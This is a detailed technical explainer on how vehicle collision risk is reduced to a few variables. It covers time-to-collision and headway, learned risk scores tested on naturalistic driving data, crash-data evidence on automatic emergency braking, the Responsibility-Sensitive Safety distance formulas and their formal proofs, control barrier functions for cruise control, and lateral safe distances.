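If the ego vehicle is closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle that holds its speed, reacts in one second and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 7.1 m to avoid a collision. The gap is the same whether the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s behind a tractor doing 5 m/s or at 30 m/s behind a lorry doing 25 m/s. If the vehicle ahead speeds up, the ego vehicle needs less room.

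The gap and the closing rate don't show whether the vehicle ahead will keep its speed. A lorry that has travelled at 25 m/s for ten minutes may still brake in the next second.

### The same time-to-collision at two speeds

Now let the car ahead brake to a stop. Assume that both cars can brake at 6 m/s² and that the ego vehicle reacts after one second. Li, Anis and colleagues derive the distance left between two cars that brake equally hard, and it follows that the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least

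v_ego × 1 s + (v_ego² − v_front²) / 12

where 12 is twice the braking rate in m/s². The table applies this formula to three situations.

| Ego vehicle's speed | Speed of car ahead | Gap | Time-to-collision | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 20 m | 4 s | 16.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 20 m | 4 s | 52.9 m |
| 14 m/s | 14 m/s | 5 m | infinite | 14 m |

The top two rows have the same gap, closing rate, time-to-collision and required deceleration. At the lower speeds, the cars stop 3.75 m apart. At the higher speeds, the ego vehicle hits the car ahead at a closing rate of 11 m/s (40 km/h), 2.1 seconds after the braking begins.

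The outcomes differ because a car's stopping distance depends on its speed over the road, and the closing rate is only the difference between the two cars' speeds. While the ego vehicle reacts, the car ahead is already slowing, so the closing rate rises. Once both cars brake equally hard, the closing rate stays constant until the car ahead stops. A car that starts at 5 m/s stops in 0.8 s, and from then on any braking by the ego vehicle reduces the closing rate. A car that starts at 25 m/s needs 4.2 s to stop, and the gap would shrink at 11 m/s for more than three of those seconds. The formula includes the same effect because v_ego² − v_front² is the closing rate multiplied by the sum of the two speeds, which is 15 m/s in the top row and 55 m/s in the row below.

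The bottom row describes ordinary tailgating, for which the required deceleration is zero. But if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it 1.3 seconds later at a closing rate of 6 m/s.

In all three rows the missing information is easy to get. The ego vehicle measures its own speed, and subtracting the closing rate from it gives the speed of the car ahead. The information is lost only when someone reduces the measurements to a single number such as time-to-collision.

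Time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, distinguishes situations that time-to-collision does not. It is 2 s in the top row, 0.67 s in the middle row and 0.36 s for the tailgater. If both cars drive at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap needed to avoid a collision is the speed times the reaction time, so the headway must be at least as long as the reaction time. In *How Much Is Too Much?*, Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) summarise research consistent with this, in which crashes remain unlikely as long as a driver's headway is at least her reaction time. They add that headways under two seconds generally raise the risk of a rear-end collision, but that no single headway is safe in all environments.

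Headway has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the closing rate. At 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m, the headway is 2 s whether the car ahead is also doing 30 m/s or is stopped. If it is stopped, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 7.5 m/s² immediately, or at 15 m/s² after a one-second reaction, which no ordinary car can achieve.

Other measures add an assumption about acceleration. De Gelder and colleagues list a "modified" time-to-collision, which allows for changing speeds, and a version that assumes the car ahead brakes at a constant rate. If that car brakes at 6 m/s², the tailgater's time-to-collision falls from infinity to 1.3 s. This assumed braking rate is another form of the behaviour limit.

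One-dimensional time-to-collision also becomes unreliable when vehicles turn or the road curves. Li, Anis and colleagues compared it in simulation with a version that models motion in three dimensions. The one-dimensional measure could be wrong by 300% for values above 1.5 s and by about 20% for values below that.

### How far ahead the numbers hold

Time-to-collision is calculated as if the present speeds stay constant, and the resulting error in position grows with the square of the time. If the car ahead brakes at a moderate 3 m/s², it falls behind its predicted position by 1.5 m after one second, 6 m after two and 24 m after four. In the example with the 20 m gap and a time-to-collision of 4 s, the error after 4 s would be larger than the gap.

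The available evidence fits this calculation. According to *HERMES*, Chen and co-authors found in 2024 that time-to-collision performed worse at prediction horizons longer than about two seconds. Alarms based on time-to-collision also become unstable at longer horizons in crowds of pedestrians, who can change direction abruptly.

Measurement errors add to the problem, especially when the closing rate is low. Suppose a sensor measures the closing rate to within 0.5 m/s and the gap is 20 m. The time-to-collision then lies between 3.6 and 4.4 s at a closing rate of 5 m/s, but between 13 and 40 s at 1 m/s. The required deceleration is much less sensitive to the error at 1 m/s, because it stays close to zero over the whole range.

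The uncertainty makes it hard to choose a threshold below which an encounter counts as dangerous. Kalantari and colleagues report that studies use thresholds from about 1.5 to 4 s, and that the choice directly affects how many conflicts are found. *Simulating the Unseen* similarly reports that researchers agree that very low values indicate danger, but not on what values between 1 and 2.5 s mean.

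### Crashes and near-crashes in everyday driving

Surrogate safety measures are hard to validate because nobody can observe risk itself. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that objectively comparing two measures is very difficult, if not impossible, so they checked whether their own method's estimates move in the expected direction. The method simulates many possible futures for the car ahead, drawn from recorded traffic, and calculates the probability of a crash across them. Their case study included three encounters that they knew to be safe, moderately safe and unsafe.

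Another approach is to test how well a measure separates recorded crashes from normal driving. In naturalistic driving studies, volunteers drive cars fitted with cameras and sensors for months, and the recordings include some crashes and near-crashes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used data from two such studies in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*. They took 180 sequences that led to a crash or near-crash and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of driving by 100 vehicles over a year. They also tested on crashes from SHRP2, a much larger American study.

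They treated every measure as a warning system that raises an alarm when the measure first crosses a threshold. Recall is the share of dangerous sequences that set off an alarm before the crash or critical moment, and precision is the share of alarms that were justified. For each measure, the table gives the share of safe sequences without a false alarm, averaged over recall from 90% to 100%, and the average warning time at a threshold where precision was at least 90%.

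| Measure | 100-Car: safe sequences without alarm | 100-Car: warning time | SHRP2: safe sequences without alarm | SHRP2: warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision in two dimensions | 80.1% | 3.29 s | 52.0% | 1.83 s |
| Time advantage | 84.0% | 2.94 s | 44.2% | 0.75 s |
| Emergency index | 83.9% | 3.45 s | 45.0% | 2.09 s |
| Generalized surrogate safety measure | 82.8% | 3.49 s | 76.5% | 2.63 s |
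| Score learned from comparisons | 97.1% | 4.32 s | 85.9% | 5.96 s |

The top three measures need no training. The two-dimensional time-to-collision includes sideways motion. Time advantage is the time gap between two road users passing the same point. The emergency index is based on how hard one of them would have to brake to keep clear of the other.

All three measures separate danger from normal driving fairly well on the 100-Car data, but they do much worse on the SHRP2 crashes. For time-to-collision on those crashes, the paper reports a precision of zero at recalls of 80% and 90%. This can't be literally true, because a measure that catches most crashes must have some justified alarms. The zeros probably mean that no threshold caught 80% of the crashes, which could happen if time-to-collision was undefined or very large until too late in many of them.

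Even the good results come from favourable conditions. The safe sequences contain no braking above 1.5 m/s² and are at least three seconds from any recorded event, so the test leaves out the firm but harmless braking that is most likely to cause false alarms. Dangerous sequences also make up 58% of the sample. At 90% recall, time advantage had 98% precision, or roughly 3 false alarms in 129 safe sequences. If only one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, the same alarm rates would produce about 260 false alarms for every justified one.

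### What learned measures add

The generalized surrogate safety measure comes from Jiao and co-authors. They trained a neural network on normal driving to predict how much space road users usually keep in a given context, such as a given combination of speeds and headings. The network returns a mean μ and a spread σ for the logarithm of the spacing s, and the risk score is the share of normal encounters in that context with more space than this one:

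score = ½ [1 − erf((ln s − μ) / (σ√2))]

Here erf is the error function, which converts a distance from the mean into a probability. Suppose drivers typically keep 20 m in some context, with σ = 0.5. A driver who keeps 10 m then gets a score of 0.92, because 92% of drivers in that context leave more room. The measure needs no crash data, but it equates unusual behavior with dangerous behavior. If nearly everyone tailgates on a certain road at rush hour, tailgating there gets a moderate score.

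Li, Zhong and colleagues start from comparisons instead. Nobody can say that a given moment has a crash probability of, say, 0.3%, but it's often clear which of two moments is more dangerous. They used three kinds of pairs. A moment shortly before a crash counts as riskier than an earlier moment in the same sequence, and a moment from a dangerous sequence as riskier than one from a safe sequence. They also altered single measurements, for instance by shortening the gap or raising the closing speed, and counted the altered version as riskier. A small network then learned a score R such that

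P(moment A is riskier than moment B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores two points more than B, the model gives an 88% probability that A is riskier. About 10,000 such pairs were enough for each training run.

The learned score had the best results in almost every column of the comparison, including on SHRP2, though it was not trained on any SHRP2 data. On the SHRP2 crashes, however, the measure by Jiao and co-authors matched its precision of 94% at a recall of 90%. Li, Zhong and colleagues ran that measure as a baseline for their own, so a test by a third team would be more convincing. The long warning times also call for some caution, because the recordings are short sequences cut around an event, and a score that is already high when a sequence begins is credited with the whole sequence as warning time.

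For choosing a reduced model, the learned score's inputs matter more than the ranking. The score uses only thirteen numbers: the gap, the relative speed and its square, the sizes of the vehicles, their speeds, the squares of their speeds, and two angles. None of them describes the road users' attention, intentions or earlier movements. Stopping distance depends on the squared speeds, which time-to-collision leaves out. The learned score beat the simple formulas using only these physical variables, and most of its improvement could come from including both speeds and the geometry of the encounter.

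Two further results support this reading. Li, Zhong and colleagues combined time advantage, the emergency index and Jiao and co-authors' measure into a weighted sum with nine adjustable numbers. On the 100-Car data, this raised the share of safe sequences without an alarm to 96.5%, nearly as high as the network's, though the warning time was only 3.58 s. When they trained the network only on pairs with altered measurements, its score reached only 61%. Evidently, the network had to learn not only that a smaller gap and a higher closing speed are worse, but also how much each variable matters, which required recordings of real conflicts.

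*HERMES* applies a learned model to whole scenes with vehicles and pedestrians at a junction. In 109,028 sequences from one signalized junction, it detected 95.7% of conflicts with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a second, similar junction, it detected 91.5% without further training. The scores measure only how well the model recognises these near-misses, not crashes.

Some researchers try to bridge that gap with extreme value theory, a statistical method that extrapolates from the most extreme observations to events beyond them. They fit a curve to the lowest recorded times-to-collision and use it to estimate how often the value should reach zero. De Gelder and colleagues note that this has successfully predicted crash frequencies, but *Simulating the Unseen* argues that the result depends on assumptions about the shape of the curve's tail, where there are few data to check them.

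### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars uses distance and closing rate to detect an impending collision with a vehicle ahead, then applies the brakes. In a simple design, a radar or camera measures both quantities, and the car brakes when the time-to-collision falls below a threshold or the required deceleration approaches the most the tyres can deliver. Actual systems vary by manufacturer, model and year.

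Emergency braking systems that use only distance and closing rate brake late on purpose. At a closing rate of 15 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 14 m to stop before a stationary obstacle, which is a time-to-collision of 0.94 s. If the system braked at 3 s, it would often interrupt drivers who were about to brake or steer around the obstacle. Braking later avoids most of these interruptions, but leaves less margin if the road is wet or a car ahead suddenly brakes harder.

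The largest body of evidence on their effect comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of car makers and NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs PARTS and analyzes the data. For the PARTS report *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine manufacturers supplied equipment data on 98 million vehicles, which MITRE matched with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. The matched data covered 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, 2.1 million of them in crashes of a kind that the systems under study might prevent.

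Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. An earlier PARTS study, from 2022, found a 50% reduction, according to NHTSA's *PARTS Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses the same data to examine injuries. The reduction was 49.1% for all front-to-rear crashes and 55.3% for those with moderate or worse injuries. A larger effect on injuries is plausible, because braking too late to avoid a collision still lowers the impact speed.

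These figures come from observational data. PARTS didn't know how many miles each car had driven, so it estimated exposure from control crashes, which are crashes that the system cannot influence. This method is called quasi-induced exposure. If cars without the system have 1,000 front-to-rear crashes for every 1,000 control crashes, and cars with it have 510, the estimated reduction is 49%. The method works if the control crashes reflect how much each group drives and in what conditions. PARTS adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit, but buyers of equipped cars may also differ in ways that police reports don't record.

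The estimates also don't isolate the effect of automatic braking. Every car with the system also had a forward collision warning, so some of the benefit may come from drivers who braked after a warning. But PARTS knew only whether a car had left the factory with the system, not whether the driver had switched it off. Including cars with inactive systems makes the estimated benefit smaller than that of a working system.

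Results for pedestrians are much weaker. Cars with pedestrian braking had about 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. In the later PARTS analysis, the reduction was 8.5% overall and 10.0% for fatal or serious injuries, though the second figure had a wide margin of error. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb may enter the car's path only a second before the impact, so distance and closing rate along the lane describe the danger less well. But pedestrians are also harder for sensors to detect than cars, especially at night, and the crash data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

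In April 2024 NHTSA adopted a federal standard that would require automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. As adopted, it required cars to avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph in specified tests, and to brake for pedestrians by day and night. The standard sets the test results a car must achieve, but manufacturers choose the formula.

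### From fewer crashes to no crashes

The PARTS results are strong evidence that the gap and the closing rate give a car useful information. Systems built around them are associated with about half as many rear-end crashes, across 168 vehicle models and many kinds of driver. These systems do not predict what a particular driver intends. The results cannot show how many of the remaining crashes involved an inactive system, a sensor that missed the car ahead, a slippery road or a threshold that made the system act too late.

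A guarantee has to hold for every motion the model permits, whereas the crash data describe an average over the motions that occurred. That average depends on how people drive, so if drivers followed more closely because they trusted the system, the same formula could prevent a smaller share of crashes. The naturalistic data are also limited by sample size. Even if a measure had raised a timely alarm in all 180 dangerous sequences from the 100-Car study, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence, assuming future conflicts resemble the recorded ones.

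The tailgater at 14 m/s shows how a system can be useful without being safe in the strong sense. Suppose her car has automatic emergency braking that triggers when the time-to-collision falls to 1.5 s. If the car 5 m ahead starts to brake at 6 m/s², the time-to-collision reaches that threshold in about half a second. If her car then immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it still hits the car ahead, but at a closing speed of 10 km/h instead of the 22 km/h it would have been if she had braked equally hard after a one-second reaction time. With a gap of just over 14 m, she could have avoided the collision by her own braking, but time-to-collision could not have warned her that she needed that gap, because it was infinite until the car ahead braked.

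## How do speeds and braking limits give a safe following distance?

The gap that the tailgater at 14 m/s needs depends on where both cars would stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, includes a formula for this gap based on the two speeds, a response time and three limits on acceleration and braking.

### Four distances

Suppose that both cars drive at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and the car ahead suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², the hardest braking the model permits. The ego vehicle takes up to half a second to respond, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The safe gap combines four distances:

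1. In half a second at 14 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 7 m.
2. The ego vehicle may be speeding up when the car ahead starts to brake. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² until it responds, it covers another 0.25 m and reaches 15 m/s.
3. Braking from 15 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 15²/8 = 28.1 m.
4. The car ahead travels 14²/16 = 12.25 m before it stops, which reduces the gap that the ego vehicle needs.

Adding the first three and subtracting the last gives 23.1 m, a headway of about 1.65 s. In general, the minimum gap is

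d_min = max(0, v_ego·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_ego + a·ρ)² / (2·b_ego) − v_front² / (2·b_front))

Here ρ is the response time, a is the strongest acceleration during that time, b_ego is the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking, and b_front is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead.

Besides adding 0.25 m, the acceleration raises the ego vehicle's speed from 14 to 15 m/s, which lengthens the braking distance by 3.6 m. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the theory, lists sample values that match the example except for a shorter response time of 0.3 s, which reduces the gap to 18.7 m.

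At 30 m/s, the limits in the example require a following distance of 79.1 m, or a headway of 2.6 s. The required headway grows with speed because the ego vehicle's braking distance exceeds the front car's by an amount that depends on the square of the speed.

### The required response

RSS calls a gap "dangerous" once it shrinks to d_min or less. The cars may still be far apart, but the ego vehicle has no margin left and must carry out the "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_ego or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is dangerous. The car ahead must not brake harder than b_front.

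The safety proof first shows that a single response prevents a collision. In the worst case, the ego vehicle accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at exactly b_ego, while the car ahead brakes at b_front throughout. If b_ego is smaller than b_front, the car ahead loses speed faster than the ego vehicle until it stops. So if the ego vehicle starts out slower, it may become the faster car, but it can't become the slower one again.

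The gap may therefore grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the ego vehicle stops, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. The cars aren't touching at the start, and the formula leaves enough room at the end, so they don't touch in between either. In the example, the car ahead stops after 1.75 s. The ego vehicle is then still moving at 10 m/s with 12.5 m to go, which is its braking distance at 4 m/s².

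Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole drive by induction:

- The drive begins with the ego vehicle standing still, and it sets off only when the gap is safe.
- While the gap stays safe, there can be no collision, because the gap is larger than d_min and so larger than zero.
- When the gap becomes dangerous, it has only just shrunk to d_min, so the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the ego vehicle has stopped.
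- If the gap is safe again, the argument starts over from there. If the ego vehicle has stopped, it starts over when the vehicle next sets off with a safe gap.

Each stretch of the drive begins with a safe gap and contains no collision, so the rear car never hits the front car. Hasuo points out that the check uses only current quantities, so the ego vehicle doesn't have to predict what the driver ahead will do. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same result to decide when a simple backup controller should take over from the main driving system.

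The induction requires a shrinking gap to pass through d_min. But the gap can instantly drop from safe to far too small if a car cuts in from the next lane, or if the car ahead swerves aside and reveals a stationary one. At 14 m/s, an ego vehicle needs a gap of 35.4 m behind a stationary car. If it was following 23.1 m behind a moving car, it may suddenly face a stationary one 30 m away, and would hit it at 6.6 m/s when braking at only 4 m/s². RSS has further rules for sideways movement, but the single-lane proof doesn't cover these cases.

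### Cars driving towards each other

The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because that car moves away from the ego vehicle as it stops. On a narrow road where two cars approach each other, both braking distances use up the gap. The same is true if the car ahead reverses quickly into a parking space. In these cases, RSS requires both cars to brake, and the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances:

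d_min = ρ·(v₁ + v₁′)/2 + v₁′²/(2·b₁) + ρ·(v₂ + v₂′)/2 + v₂′²/(2·b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds, v₁′ = v₁ + a·ρ and v₂′ = v₂ + a·ρ are the speeds after the response time, and b₁ and b₂ are the cars' required braking rates. If both cars drive at 14 m/s and the other numbers stay as before, each needs 35.4 m, for a total of 70.8 m, about three times the gap for following.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow b₁ and b₂ to differ because they think a car on the wrong side of the road should brake harder than one on the correct side. If the car on the correct side has to brake at only 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², the safe gap grows to 80.1 m. Both cars must brake to a full stop, whereas a car following another may release its brakes as soon as the gap is safe again.

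The guarantee is weaker for oncoming traffic than for car following, because it also depends on the oncoming driver braking. If she keeps driving towards the ego vehicle after it has stopped, she will hit it. Under RSS, she would then be responsible for the collision.

### When the ego vehicle has the better brakes

The proof that the gap is smallest at the start or at the end requires b_ego to be smaller than b_front, an assumption Hasuo calls "crucial". Without it, the cars can collide before they stop, even if their calculated stopping points are safely apart.

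Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined this case in a project supported by Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time. Suppose both cars drive at 14 m/s, but now the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at no more than 4 m/s². The original formula gives a negative number, which it rounds up to a safe gap of zero. But the ego vehicle needs half a second to respond, and by then it may be doing 15 m/s and the other car 12 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 0.75 m. It shrinks by another 1.1 m before the ego vehicle's harder braking brings the two speeds level at 9 m/s. The minimum safe gap is therefore about 1.9 m.

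The extra check that Koopman and colleagues propose calculates the gap at the moment when the speeds are equal. The ego vehicle loses

(v_ego − v_front)·ρ + ½·(a + b_front)·ρ²

during the response time. If r is the closing rate at the end of that time, it loses a further r² / (2·(b_ego − b_front)) until the speeds match. The safe gap is the larger of this total and the original d_min. The check applies only when the ego vehicle has the better brakes and is the faster car at the end of the response time.

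This doesn't contradict the original proof, which states the assumption about braking. It matters when an engineer enters the ego vehicle's real braking ability and a low braking limit for an old lorry. One remedy is to set b_ego below what the brakes can achieve. The ego vehicle may still brake harder, because the proper response sets only a minimum. With b_ego and b_front both at 4 m/s², the original formula is valid and gives 10.9 m. This is 9 m more than necessary, but the formula then needs no second check.

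### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof by hand can miss a case, especially when it has to cover several combinations of which vehicle brakes harder and which stops first. Researchers have therefore redone the proof in proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

Rizaldi and Immler (2026), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, use the proof assistant Isabelle. They start from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a safe distance but doesn't define it in metres. In the first part of their work, both cars brake at once and at constant rates, and neither drives backwards. There are three possibilities:

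- If the ego vehicle stops before the point where the car ahead started to brake, there is no collision.
- If it would stop level with the other car's stopping point or beyond it, there is a collision.
- If it stops between the two points, there is a collision exactly when the ego vehicle starts faster, brakes harder and stops sooner, and the gap is no larger than (v_ego − v_front)² / (2·(b_ego − b_front)).

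The last possibility is that the vehicles collide while both are still braking. For example, suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car 3 m ahead is driving at 14 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Based on stopping distances alone, the ego vehicle would stop 2.5 m behind the other car, but it would actually hit it after 0.63 seconds. Avoiding the collision requires an initial gap of 4.5 m.

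Rizaldi and Immler also require the ego vehicle to stop before the car ahead does, a condition missing from the check by Koopman and colleagues. For example, an ego vehicle travels at 14 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² with no response time, and the car ahead travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead stops almost at once, so the ego vehicle needs a gap of only 12.1 m. The formula by Koopman and colleagues gives 21.1 m, which is safe but longer than necessary, because it continues the deceleration of the car ahead past standstill, as if that car then reversed.

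Rizaldi and Immler use these cases to build a program that decides whether a given gap is safe. They prove that, within the model, the program accepts a gap if and only if no collision follows. A second part of their work adds the reaction time.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved the RSS rules themselves. They used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine sudden decisions with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for that logic. In their model, a controller repeatedly checks the gap. If the gap is safe, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits. Otherwise, the proper response applies. The cars then move according to the equations of motion until the next check, at most ρ seconds later.

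To prove something about a loop that may run any number of times, one needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every round. For two cars driving in the same direction, Strauss and Mitsch use the condition that the ego vehicle's stopping point never lies beyond that of the car ahead:

x_ego + v_ego²/(2·b_ego) ≤ x_front + v_front²/(2·b_front)

Here x_ego is the position of the ego vehicle's front bumper and x_front is the position of the other car's rear bumper. The response time doesn't appear in the invariant. The safe distance includes it to ensure that the invariant still holds after up to ρ seconds of free driving.

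They made two additions to the original argument. First, they proved that d_min is the shortest safe distance, because with any smaller gap, some behaviour within the limits leads to a collision. Second, they covered oncoming traffic, with the same required braking for both cars. They treated the two directions as separate models and assumed that a driver must stop and change gear to switch between them. Sideways motion has no such stop between left and right, which is one reason they left the proof for that case to future research.

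Strauss and Mitsch also used the model to derive monitors, which check whether the model permits each step of a simulated drive. In one test, the rear car had a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when a proper response could still have prevented the collision that followed.

These projects prove that the distance formula is correct under its assumptions, but they can't show that the assumptions fit a real road. For example, cars in all of these models brake at a constant rate. Strauss and Mitsch note that a model with tyre friction would need harder mathematics because its equations of motion have no simple solution.

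### The same rule as a control barrier function

An ego vehicle that only follows the RSS response can drive freely until the gap becomes dangerous and then has to brake at 4 m/s². Passengers would prefer it to slow down gradually. Control engineers achieve this with a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. The controller must choose its actions so that

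dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Even if it shrinks as fast as permitted, it falls to half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never becomes negative. An older version of the method required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. A car under that rule could never give up any of its margin, even with a kilometre of free road ahead.

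Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, apply the idea to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed unless a slower car is in the way. Their first version uses a fixed headway. A rule of thumb asks for a gap in metres of at least half the speed in km/h, which is a headway of 1.8 s, so h = g − 1.8·v_ego. Since the gap changes at the rate v_front − v_ego, the condition on h becomes a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration:

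a_ego ≤ (v_front − v_ego + γ·h) / 1.8

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car at 15 m/s, and γ is 1 per second. Then h is 4 m, and the ego vehicle must brake at at least 0.56 m/s². If the gap were 36 m, h would be zero and the ego vehicle would have to brake at 2.8 m/s² or more.

At each moment, the controller solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the wheel force that best tracks the chosen speed without breaking this limit. The controller may miss the chosen speed but must keep the headway. Ames and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 22 m/s approaching another travelling at 10 m/s. The car kept the required headway and reached its target speed whenever traffic allowed, but it accelerated and braked more sharply than is comfortable because nothing in the problem limited the force.

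The limit on braking force creates a more serious difficulty. If the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and is 54 m behind a lorry at 5 m/s, h is zero and the formula requires braking at 13.9 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. Ames and colleagues therefore derive new barrier functions that include the braking limits of both cars. Under these functions, a state is safe only if the permitted braking is enough to maintain the headway from then on.

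Maintaining a fixed headway doesn't guarantee the RSS distance. With the limits from the first example and both cars at the same speed, a 1.8 s headway gives a gap longer than d_min below about 59 km/h and shorter above it. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the gap is 54 m, but d_min is 79.1 m.

To get the RSS condition itself, one can build h from the stopping distances. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, does this for a motorway planner, with no response time and the same braking limit b for both cars:

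h = g + v_front²/(2b) − v_ego²/(2b)

If the controller always assumes that the car ahead is braking at b, the condition on h works out as

a_ego ≤ b·(γ·h / v_ego − 1)

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and γ = 3 per second. At a gap of 10 m, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 5 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder, and as the gap approaches zero, the required braking approaches 6 m/s². The braking therefore builds up before the vehicle reaches the boundary, whereas the RSS response would begin only at the boundary. These gaps are very short because the example has no response time. A real car would need h = g − d_min, with the response time included in d_min.

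### One neighbour at a time

When the ego vehicle has several neighbours, RSS computes an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. With eight neighbours, this takes eight short calculations instead of one for each of the 6,561 combinations of what they might do. The safety proof likewise uses a separate induction for each pair of cars.

The car behind adds only the requirement that the ego vehicle brake no harder than b_front. In a column of cars with the limits from the first example, a car in the middle may have to brake at 4 m/s² or more for the car ahead and at no more than 8 m/s² for the car behind. It can do both because b_ego is smaller than b_front, which the distance formula already assumes.

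If RSS also required a driver to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, its requirements could conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the ego vehicle would then have to consider all its neighbours together, which would take much more computation and a different kind of proof.

Wang's planner includes a milder form of such a rule. It tries to keep a safe distance from both the car ahead and the car behind, and puts all its constraints into one optimisation problem. This problem may have no solution, for instance when another driver cuts in illegally. The planner then requires only that it avoid a collision with the car behind, not that it keep a safe distance from it. It also allows more time to restore any safe distance already lost.

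### No collision caused by the ego vehicle

Hasuo compares the RSS rules to a contract. Each driver keeps to certain limits and may rely on the others to do the same. If everyone does so, there are no collisions. If only the ego vehicle does, it never causes a collision, but others may still cause one.

The proof also doesn't apply when the physical assumptions fail. Koopman and colleagues list examples such as brakes that fade from heat, a boulder that stops the car ahead abruptly, and a lorry that slides backwards down an icy hill. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip. The car ahead may brake on a strip that traffic has cleared of snow while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. If the ego vehicle in the first example brakes at only 2 m/s² instead of 4, it hits the other car at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h), even though it kept the full 23.1 m distance.

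Under RSS, the ego vehicle must do more than avoid blame. If another driver doesn't respond properly, the ego vehicle must brake or steer to prevent a crash whenever it can do so without breaking the rules towards anyone else. It plans this manoeuvre by assuming that the other car will keep its present acceleration, or keep its present deceleration until it stops. The other driver may do something else, so this extra rule doesn't guarantee that the crash will be avoided.

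The limits also determine who counts as having "caused" a crash. Hasuo notes that developers and standards bodies want a clear boundary of responsibility, and that RSS provides one by making whoever broke the rules liable. But suppose the driver in the example brakes at 9 m/s² because a child has run into the road, and the ego vehicle hits her from behind. The single-lane rules would make her responsible for the crash if b_front were 8 m/s², but at 10 m/s² they would have allowed her braking and required the ego vehicle to keep a larger gap.

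## How are turns, lane changes, pedestrians and cyclists reduced to a few variables?

The safe following distance depends on a single gap because both cars stay in one lane. If a van drifts across the lane line or a cyclist crosses the road, the gap along the lane may not indicate the danger at all. Models of these situations need a few more variables, and the choice of variables depends on how the two road users' paths meet.

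### Distances along and across the lane

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use lane coordinates, which give each car's position along and across the lane. They draw the lane's centre line from straight pieces and arcs of circles. Every point in the lane then has exactly one pair of coordinates, as long as no bend has a radius smaller than twice the lane's width (7 m for a 3.5 m lane). The position across the lane is measured in lane widths, so a car that follows the edge of a widening lane keeps the same coordinate across the lane, and the model doesn't classify it as changing lanes.

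RSS defines a safe lateral (sideways) distance in much the same way as the safe following distance. In the worst case, two vehicles side by side both accelerate towards each other at a_lat for the response time ρ. Each then brakes its sideways motion at b_lat until that motion stops. If u is a vehicle's sideways speed towards the other, it covers

s = ρ·(u + u′)/2 + u′²/(2·b_lat), where u′ = u + a_lat·ρ

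The safe lateral distance is the sum of the two vehicles' values of s, plus a small margin μ.

The van from the first section was one metre to the side of the ego vehicle and drifting towards it at 0.5 m/s. If ρ is 0.5 s, a_lat is 0.2 m/s², b_lat is 0.8 m/s² and μ is 0.1 m, the van may cover 0.50 m and the ego vehicle, which is driving straight, 0.03 m. Adding μ gives a safe distance of 0.63 m. The van reaches that distance after about 0.7 s and then has another half-second before it must start to straighten out. If it does, at least 10 cm remain between the vehicles.

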